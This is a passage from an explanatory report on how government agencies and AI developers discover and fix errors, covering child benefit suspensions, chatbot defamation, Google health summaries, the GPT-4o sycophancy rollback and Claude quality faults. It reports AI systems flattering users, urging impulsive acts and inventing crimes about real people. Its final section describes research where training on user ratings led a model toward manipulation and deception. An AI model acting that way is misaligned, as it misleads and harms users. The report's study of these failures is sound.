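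The press may have been only partly responsible for the correction. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had realised around mid-October that it needed to act, as more parents phoned. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open cases in mid-September to 19% in early November. By the time The Detail's first article appeared, HMRC had already restored payments to 180 families in Northern Ireland, though questions from reporters and politicians may have prompted that.

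Formal complaints would have been a poor way to detect the error. The number of complaints about child benefit did not rise while HMRC was suspending payments to thousands of eligible parents. HMRC later cited the low levels of complaints and compensation when discussing how claimants had fared. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of those whose benefit it had wrongly stopped. Parents who had spent weeks getting their money back may not have wanted to start another claim.

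HMRC also had a warning before anyone complained. About 80% of the Northern Ireland families flagged in the pilot were legitimate claimants, according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*, but an internal assessment called the risk of such errors "remote". The pilot looked successful overall because 61% of the parents HMRC investigated were ineligible. A breakdown by region would have revealed the problem.

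HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October and restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November, after a simplified check of tax records. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases it eventually confirmed as eligible. The National Audit Office supported the use of travel data but criticised how HMRC had managed it. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and staff had dropped the early employment check without formally assessing the risk. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further parliamentary inquiry.

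The programme restarted in March 2026. It again checks employment first and now includes ferry and rail records, and parents get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. These systemic corrections help people who never phoned. A gap still seems to remain for Northern Ireland parents. HMRC excludes those who travelled to Ireland, but since April it has again included those who flew elsewhere. A self-employed parent who took Maria's route could still come under suspicion, because crossing the land border leaves no record and the employment check doesn't cover self-employment.

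### Why one error came to light sooner

| | Michigan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| How victims found out | Often from a bill or a seized tax refund, after missing an online notice | A missing payment and a letter |
| What would show the mistake | Old weekly wage records, or the truth about why a job ended | A current job in Britain or a child at school there |
| Who could link the cases | Legal advisers and appeal judges | Parents, members of Parliament and reporters |
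| Who publicised them | Lawyers, local media and later a member of Congress | A local news site, national media and members of Parliament |
| Time until the operator paused or stopped | Nearly two years | Less than three months |

The British errors were easy to prove, which helped in two ways. HMRC cleared more than a third of the eligible parents using tax records it already held, without their having to send anything. The mistake was also obvious to outsiders, since a reporter didn't need to understand benefits law to see that a man who had worked in the same Belfast job since 2016 had not emigrated. In Michigan, a reporter would have had to decide whether to believe the worker or the employer.

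Cases were easier to link in Britain because the letters gave parents a detail they could compare, and because the worst errors were concentrated in a small place, Northern Ireland. The 744 families there were divided among 18 members of Parliament, or about 41 per member, compared with about 22 in the rest of the country. If one family in 20 contacts its member, the Poisson distribution again gives the chance that a given member hears from at least three families, which is about 34% in Northern Ireland and about 10% elsewhere. Families in Northern Ireland were also more likely to tell the same story, about Dublin, while families elsewhere described cancelled holidays, ferries and other causes.

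Two cases can't show how much each of these conditions mattered, because they all favoured Britain. Britain's cases also came in a surge that was easier to notice. HMRC opened more than 5,000 in its busiest week, whereas MiDAS averaged fewer than 2,000 fully automated findings a month. An accusation of fraud may also be harder to discuss in public than a suspended payment. And since both errors came to light, the comparison can't show why other errors are never discovered.

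### Money paid to people who weren't entitled to it

The 9,300 parents whom HMRC found ineligible had no reason to complain about being paid. After receiving a claim for a newborn, HMRC might have no further contact with the family until the child turned 16. Checks against travel data, in effect a police patrol, exposed these unreported errors, but the checks produced so many mistakes of their own that complaints, the fire alarm, were needed to correct them.

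HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year, or 2% of child benefit spending, to fraud and error. This estimate rose when HMRC adopted a more accurate method in 2023–24, although no new complaints had prompted the change.

Michigan's unemployment agency later made the opposite mistake on a much larger scale. According to InsuranceNewsNet, it paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic and, for part of that time, had switched off a tool for spotting suspicious claims. Another Michigan department now uses AI to help review more food-aid cases. An expert quoted in Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites MiDAS as a reason for caution.

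HMRC's restarted programme seems better targeted. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July 2026, almost half involved ineligible parents, up from 39% in the first round. But HMRC now expects to save less than planned, so it has proposed searching further back in the travel records. It promises to exclude absences that ended before a parent's claim began, and to avoid investigating the same person twice over the same trip.

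## False AI answers about people and health

HMRC could restart child benefit that it had wrongly stopped because it kept a record of each family's claim that it could change. A chatbot keeps no such record of the people it describes. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The model calculates which words are likely using billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on text. Those numbers can lead the model to produce a false statement about someone even if nobody ever wrote it.

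*The Right Tool for the Job* (2026), a paper on privacy protections, gives the example of a chatbot that answers staff questions for a human resources department. If the chatbot invents a fact about an employee, the employee has no stored entry to correct or erase, because the claim did not exist until the chatbot produced it.

Search engines are much easier to correct. Europeans can ask Google to drop a page from the results for their name, and Google can comply by changing its index. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals, so people clearly don't need a public following to file one. Google rejects most requests in the categories that make up nearly half of the total.

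### Ways to stop a false answer

The crudest way to stop false answers about a person is to make the chatbot cut off its response whenever that person's name comes up. This helps only people whose names are blocked, since the model can still generate false claims that others committed crimes.

A filter on answers that catches a single false sentence about a mayor is as narrow as a name block, but one that checks every accusation made against a named person could help people who have never complained. Neither filter changes the model, and Staufer warns that filters may not stop it from revealing what it has memorised.

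Developers can also connect the model to a source, usually web search, so it can draw on published pages. This helps many people at once, but it may not help someone with no public profile, because there may be no page about them.

Developers can go furthest by removing the offending documents and retraining the model from scratch, but this is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust an existing model to make it "forget" something, but they aren't guaranteed to work, and researchers have often recovered the supposedly forgotten material. Both approaches require the developer to know what to remove, and when a model has invented a criminal conviction, there may be no document to remove. Training the model to answer "I don't know who that is" when it lacks information about a person would be closer to a systemic correction.

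Checking whether a fix has worked is also hard, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a false accusation appears in 2% of answers about a person. Someone who asks ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of never seeing it, and could easily conclude that the problem has gone away. If 1,000 other people each ask once, about 20 will still read the accusation. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 answers in a row without it.

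### Complaints about false statements

A false answer often harms someone other than the person who reads it. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, heard from members of the public that answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), the answers also included a claim that he had served time in prison. Hood was in fact the whistleblower in the case (University of Technology Sydney legal commentary, 2024).

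Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) quotes an Ars Technica report that the company agreed within that time to filter out the false statements. Hood later dropped the case. He told The Courier, a local newspaper, that suing would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and that he would otherwise have been happy to make it a test case.

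In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when the name David Mayer came up. Reporters found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza caused the same error. An article copied in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that cuts off the answer before it reaches the user. According to 404 Media, Turley, a law professor, had written a blog post saying that ChatGPT defamed him. Willison (2024) notes that many of the others had also complained of defamation. OpenAI soon lifted the block on David Mayer.

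The filter applied only to OpenAI's consumer apps, so programmers who used the same models through its API, the interface for building other software, could still get answers containing the names, and perhaps the falsehoods too. The filter also created a problem for other people with a blocked name. For example, another David Faber could not have asked ChatGPT to improve a CV with his name at the top.

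Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, calls himself a "regular person", according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. On 20 March 2025, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) took his complaint to Norway's data protection authority, citing the accuracy principle in the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Holmen asked the authority to fine OpenAI, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

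By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, so it no longer had to rely on the model's parameters alone to answer questions about Holmen. Web search may have made the accusation less likely without removing whatever had led the model to produce it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative influencer, sued Meta in April 2025. Fortune's *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* describes his allegation that Meta's chatbot had falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that, under the settlement, Starbuck would advise Meta's product policy team on reducing political bias and invented answers.

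Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could question Google directly. At a Senate hearing, she pressed a Google representative about Gemma, a family of AI models that the company offers to developers, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). Gemma had linked her and Starbuck to false child abuse allegations. She then found that Gemma had also made up a sexual misconduct accusation against her. Android Authority quotes her objection that the links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated news articles.

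On 31 October 2025 Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive. Hours later, Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google explained that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had never intended. Developers could still use the model through the API, according to Outlook Business.

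| Complainant | False statement | Means of being heard | Time to response | Change | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Guilty of bribery and jailed | Public office, threat to sue, international press | Within 28 days | Filter on the false statements; ChatGPT later refused his name | Dropped the case because of cost |
| Jonathan Turley | Defamatory, by his account | Blog and television audience | Not disclosed | Name block in the ChatGPT apps | No known lawsuit |
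| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Killed two of his sons | noyb and a data protection complaint | Web search came before the complaint | Web search for all users | Complaint filed in March 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | Took part in the Capitol riot | Large following and a lawsuit | Settlement after just over three months | Advisory role at Meta | Settled with Meta; also sued Google |
| Marsha Blackburn | Sexual misconduct | Seat in the Senate and a published letter | Hours | Gemma withdrawn from AI Studio | No known lawsuit |

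Senator Blackburn got the fastest response, which is consistent with the suspicion that influence matters. Removing Gemma from AI Studio also went further than a name block, because it protected everyone on that site from the same kind of false answer. But it left the model unchanged, and Blackburn wrote again on 21 November to complain that Google had not responded meaningfully.

Besides audience size, these cases differ in how easily the company could withdraw its product and what help the person complaining had. Google could take a developers' model off one website with little disruption, while OpenAI could hardly have withdrawn ChatGPT over one mayor's complaint. Holmen had no following, but noyb gave him lawyers and helped him get press attention. Victoria Legal Aid similarly helped Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato in the Robodebt cases.

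Hood's and Starbuck's disputes both ended without a court deciding whether a developer must correct false statements its model generates, so neither is a precedent for other people whom a chatbot falsely calls criminals.

As with the Apple Card, prominent complaints may also draw attention away from other faults. In *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), a statement from her office, Senator Blackburn linked Gemma's made-up claims to what she called a history of smearing conservatives. Starbuck's new role also covered political bias. Fewer invented answers would help everyone, but a search for political bias could easily miss false murder stories about private people.

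### Google's health answers

A wrong health answer usually names nobody, so no one has a reputation to defend. In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), one Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying.

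Digital Watch's *Concerns raised over Google AI Overviews and health advice* notes that the newspaper also found misleading answers about liver blood tests. For the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the Overview gave numbers without explaining that normal ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. A person with serious liver disease could have compared their results with those numbers and concluded that they were healthy.

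Google stopped showing Overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". But Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust warned that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still brought up the same faulty summaries, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Several hours after the *Guardian* published its story about the removals, the reworded searches no longer produced Overviews either, according to TechBriefly (2026), which cites tests by the news site TechCrunch.

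Google may have added a few more phrases to a list or made a broader change. Outsiders can't tell which by testing a handful of searches, and Google told the *Guardian* that it does not comment on individual removals but works on broad improvements. iAfrica adds that users could still put the same question to AI Mode, a separate Google feature.

Google also said that its clinicians had reviewed the searches and found that, in many instances, the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. This could be true of the liver numbers, but a range copied correctly from a good website can still mislead a patient it doesn't apply to.

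Google had described a much broader response to a sillier set of mistakes in 2024. Soon after it launched AI Overviews in the United States, people shared screenshots of answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, Google said the rocks answer came from a satirical article, one of very few pages on the subject. It also said that almost nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that many other screenshots were fake.

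Google said that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on satire and on advice from user-generated content, and that it did not simply "fix" queries one by one. If so, public ridicule led to corrections that helped people who asked quite different questions, which suggests that publicity can produce more than narrow patches. Yet the answer about rocks was probably much less dangerous than the advice about pancreatic cancer, which patients had good reason to look up and could easily have believed.

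The 2024 changes included extra restrictions on health answers, but they didn't prevent the errors the *Guardian* found. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique searches that showed an Overview. That policy covered harmful, obscene and similar material, so a plausible but incomplete table of test results might not have counted as a violation.

### Errors that never reach the press

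These errors all drew enough attention for reporters to write about them. The table of complainants would look the same if a thousand other people had told OpenAI about invented convictions and never heard back. A case can also become news because the company responded, as with Gemma, so ignored complaints may be missing even when the complainant is well known. Databases of AI incidents that draw on press reports have the same bias.

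Many harmful health answers probably never lead to a complaint. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what the chatbot had advised.

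Someone who is wrongly reassured about a symptom by a chatbot may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis months later. DeVerna and colleagues report that about a third of American adults were using AI for health information by March 2026, so even a low rate of such errors could harm many people.

### Tests on ordinary names

Researchers can avoid the bias in press reports by choosing the questions themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the open model's developers tried to make it invent lawsuits and biographies for private people. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. Its other answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person, although results varied a lot between languages and names. This is encouraging because people in Holmen's position would benefit without having to complain, but it is only one developer's test of its own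 model.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) examined eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and built a tool for checking what a model associates with a person's name. Such a tool could help people find errors to complain about, since most don't know what chatbots tell strangers about them.

Staufer's earlier study measured associations for 200 people across 15 models. It compared how likely each model found a true statement, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", with alternatives such as "nurse". Some professions are likely for anybody, so the study also compared Jane with a generic "this person". In simplified form, the score is

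score = ln(probability given Jane / probability given "this person").

If "biologist" has a probability of 8% for Jane and 1% for "this person", it scores ln 8, or about 2.1. If "nurse" has 6% and 5%, it scores only about 0.2. When the true answer ranks first, the model has probably learned something about Jane in particular. (The full measure also adjusts for people with similar names.)

Models had memorised more about people with a larger presence on the web. A model with little information to identify someone may invent details. False answers may therefore be more likely about obscure people, who also have less chance of publicising the errors. But strangers ask about obscure people less often, so these results don't show who suffers more false statements overall.

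### Sampled health answers

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is a useful comparison with the *Guardian*'s health examples. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7% of them returned an Overview. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages Google cited. People rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

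The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. No cited page mentioned most of these claims, but a cited page directly contradicted 2.7% of all claims. About 58% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Some of the support may have been on social media pages that the researchers did not collect. Under the most generous assumption about those pages, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

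Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims of the 19 categories, at about 5%, compared with about 14% for shopping, even excluding trending product searches. Readers of the *Guardian* could easily have assumed that health was Google's weakest subject. Health errors may still deserve more attention, because a wrong answer about cancer can do far more damage than one about shoes.

However, the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews, and trending searches may not resemble the questions patients ask after a blood test. The test measures whether an Overview agrees with the pages it cites, not whether it is medically accurate. If Google was right that good websites supported the liver numbers, the Overview that gave them could have passed even though it omitted what patients needed to know.

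*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test that judged the answers themselves and reports that a fifth of those from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% for health Overviews, because it covers different products and counts bad answers rather than unsupported claims.

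Language may matter more than either average suggests. DeVerna and colleagues cite research in which health answers were substantially less accurate in other languages than in English. *Apertus 1.5* showed a similar weakness. When its developers asked questions that assumed harmful health advice was correct, the model consistently warned users of the harm, except in the one language they tested that had little training text. The developers knew about this gap without a complaint but released the model anyway because it did better than other commonly used open models.

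## User feedback at OpenAI and Anthropic

Senator Blackburn complained about Gemma in a published letter. Most chatbot users can complain more quickly by pressing a thumbs-down button beside each answer. This rarely gets that answer corrected, but the developer may use the click, along with many others, to change how the model answers everyone. Users can also press a thumbs-up button when they like an answer, and some do so when the answer is wrong.

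### How ratings train a model

Feedback training means adjusting an AI model towards answers that people rated well. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe the standard version:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices.
3. The chatbot's model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

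The reward model saves people from having to read every answer in the third step. It typically gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that about 73% of people would pick A. The score predicts approval and doesn't measure whether the answer is true. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

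Developers usually pay people to make these comparisons. Clicks from users cost nothing and come from real conversations, but each click judges a single answer, so developers need a slightly different method to learn from them. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with additional comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

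Companies now also train models on artificial examples based on written principles. But human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

### Who presses the buttons

Users rate few conversations, at least when they are working. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 software developers who used the assistant Cider Chat over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of their conversations contained a rating.

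An older public chatbot got far more feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of its users rated something and that 19% of conversations contained a rating. That chatbot was a research project that invited the public to help improve it, so the 2% figure is probably a better guide to a commercial assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give a comparable figure for ChatGPT or Claude when they explained the faults described below.

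If users rate 2% of conversations, very few rare harms will be among them. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and encourages somebody to do something dangerous in 100 of them. The developer would get ratings for about 20,000 conversations, including perhaps two of the dangerous ones, and the users in those two might have pressed thumbs-up.

Praise also seems less reliable than complaint. Paid workers who checked users' ratings of the research chatbot agreed with 79% of the dislikes but only 70% of the likes, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

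Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to find out who gives feedback. Daily users were more likely to press the feedback buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. Of the 78 people who had not used any of the feedback features, about a third did not know the features existed. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product's performance, and reporting a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed reasons. The survey can't show what share of all users give feedback, because the researchers sought out people who had. Respondents were also mostly young men, and ChatGPT has many more users now.

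Some of the people with the most reason to complain cannot use the rating buttons. Brian Hood learned from other people that ChatGPT was calling him a criminal, and someone in that position has no conversation of their own to rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that users who did submit a rating could not change it, so someone who discovered a month later that the advice was bad could not take back a thumbs-up.

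In Prendergast's model, people who gain from an official's mistake keep quiet about it. Thumbs-up buttons make this problem worse, because a user who likes a wrong answer can vote for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

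OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The company already trained its models on a mixture of signals for, among other things, whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

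An invented example shows how a modest change in the mixture could do this. A user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval has a weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

Training would favour the flattering answer once w is more than a third. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer would score higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 0.4, the flattering answer would score higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores from each signal had not changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

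OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launching it. Its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy in any of the tests that decided whether a model could launch. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like the update. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

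OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, even though testers were uneasy, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was less independent than it looked because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped make the model flattering. Training a model towards answers that get better ratings will probably also improve its results on a test that counts those ratings.

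A closer look at the ratings might not have helped either, because people whom a chatbot encourages in a rash decision may be as pleased as other users until they face the consequences.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It had not proactively announced the change because it expected the difference to be subtle, so users had to notice it for themselves. Many did, and posted about it. The critics included Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) called it a big story and said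 he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Button feedback had therefore helped persuade OpenAI to approve the update, and OpenAI appears to have reversed it because of public complaints. OpenAI said it had spent the weekend watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but did not separate public posts from button clicks. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

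OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's flattery quickly. Unlike the filters that stopped ChatGPT from printing a few people's names, the fix reached all of its roughly 500 million weekly users, including many who had never noticed the flattery or had enjoyed it. Prominent critics may have hastened the correction, but the fault was also unusually easy to expose, because anyone could ask ChatGPT a silly question and post a screenshot of the answer. OpenAI also still had the old version and could restore it.

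Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers might notice more problems than a random sample of users would, but people who sign up to test a chatbot are unlikely to resemble those who rely on it in a crisis.

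### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Three months later, users made the opposite complaint. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign to save GPT-4o, reports that people flooded a Reddit question-and-answer session with Altman to say that the new model was stupider and to ask for the old one back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

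The protest helped preserve a model with a known weakness, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic. The restored model was not, however, the one that OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

The protesters may still have had good reasons. A model can be both warm and accurate, and people who had built their work or habits around GPT-4o lost something when OpenAI removed it. But nobody could tell from the protest how often GPT-4o had misled people, because those who had believed its flattery had no reason to complain about it and may have been among its strongest defenders.

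The campaign failed in the end, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Eight months later supporters were still posting daily, and 量子位 describes one who wanted OpenAI to release the model's parameters so that others could run it. OpenAI was also about to withdraw the oldest version of GPT-4o it still offered to programmers, but it was keeping newer ones.

Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports a similar reaction to the retirement of a much newer model that November, with fans calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. If people protest whenever OpenAI retires a familiar model, it can learn little from their protests about whether the new model makes more mistakes.

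### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In the same month that GPT-5 came out, Anthropic's Claude models began giving some people worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August, software developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly limiting the model to save computing power.

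Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline in Claude's response quality to three separate faults in the systems that run the models and denies that the company ever reduces quality because of demand.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, from 5 August until a fix on 4 September, which reached every platform by 18 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Requests went to servers set up for a different version |
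| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, 25 August–4 September; Opus 3 until 12 September; probably some Sonnet 4 requests | Not published | The model sometimes lost its most likely next word |

The routing error affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days without being traced, much as the invented operator in the first section took no action until it had heard five complaints. Then, on 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, and many more requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. The company fixed the routing six days later.

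The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again. If 1,000 users made 50 requests each and 0.8% of the requests went wrong, there would be 400 bad answers. If these were scattered at random, about 331 people would get a bad answer, usually only one, and most would ignore it. If the routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would get only bad answers. They would be certain that something was broken, but the other 992 would tell them that Claude was working fine.

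About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud had much less reason to believe the complaints, because the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming assistant may write a faulty line, correct it on the next attempt and still pass the test, even though the user finds the process more frustrating. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports together looked like random complaints and did not point to a single cause.

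Privacy rules were another obstacle. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its engineers have limited access to conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported as feedback. These limits protect people from having strangers read their chats, but they make Anthropic more dependent on users who complain, because a user's report gives engineers an example to study as well as alerting them to a problem.

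The complaints eventually helped Anthropic find the faults, and the company thanked users for their detailed reports in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Users were right that Claude had got worse, but by Anthropic's account, those who suspected deliberate throttling were wrong about the cause. As with the Apple Card, a complaint can be a good reason to investigate even when its explanation is mistaken.

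According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic planned to use more sensitive tests, run quality checks in more places and build better tools for investigating users' reports.

### More complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published another account of faults that its users had noticed first. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect programmers who used Claude directly through the API, so the new tests of Anthropic's servers would not necessarily have caught them.

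The longest-lasting change was a response to complaints from some users that Claude Code thought for so long that it appeared to freeze. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, which its tests suggested would save a lot of time but slightly reduce quality. Other users then complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people didn't change it, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

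The users who complained about waiting may not have been the ones who later complained about quality. An operator that responds to whichever group is currently complaining can end up alternating between two mistakes. It is also hard to tell whether users who never changed the setting were satisfied or didn't know that their answers had got worse.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

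The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. Staff also often used a different version of Claude Code from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the exact version customers get.

The final change, made on 16 April, was an instruction that told Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had found no problem. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Broader testing before the release could probably have caught this error without any complaints.

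Claude Code's users are unusually good at reporting errors because they are mostly programmers, who can reproduce a fault, compare versions and describe what went wrong. One user quoted by InfoQ explained how the instruction to be brief could lead Claude to skip rereading its source material, and devised a workaround. Anthropic credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

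Clear, documented complaints were also more successful in Haendler and Heimer's study, but a refund went only to the person who asked. Anthropic's repair of Claude Code also helped people who had never complained, and the company reset usage limits for every subscriber. Someone using a chatbot to write to a landlord would have much more trouble than a programmer proving that its answers had got slightly worse, but would benefit if a programmer had already reported the same fault.

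### Training on simulated users

Degraded answers annoy users, so the company has some chance of hearing about the fault. Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when harmful answers please users instead (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the part of users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings:

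- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see the error.
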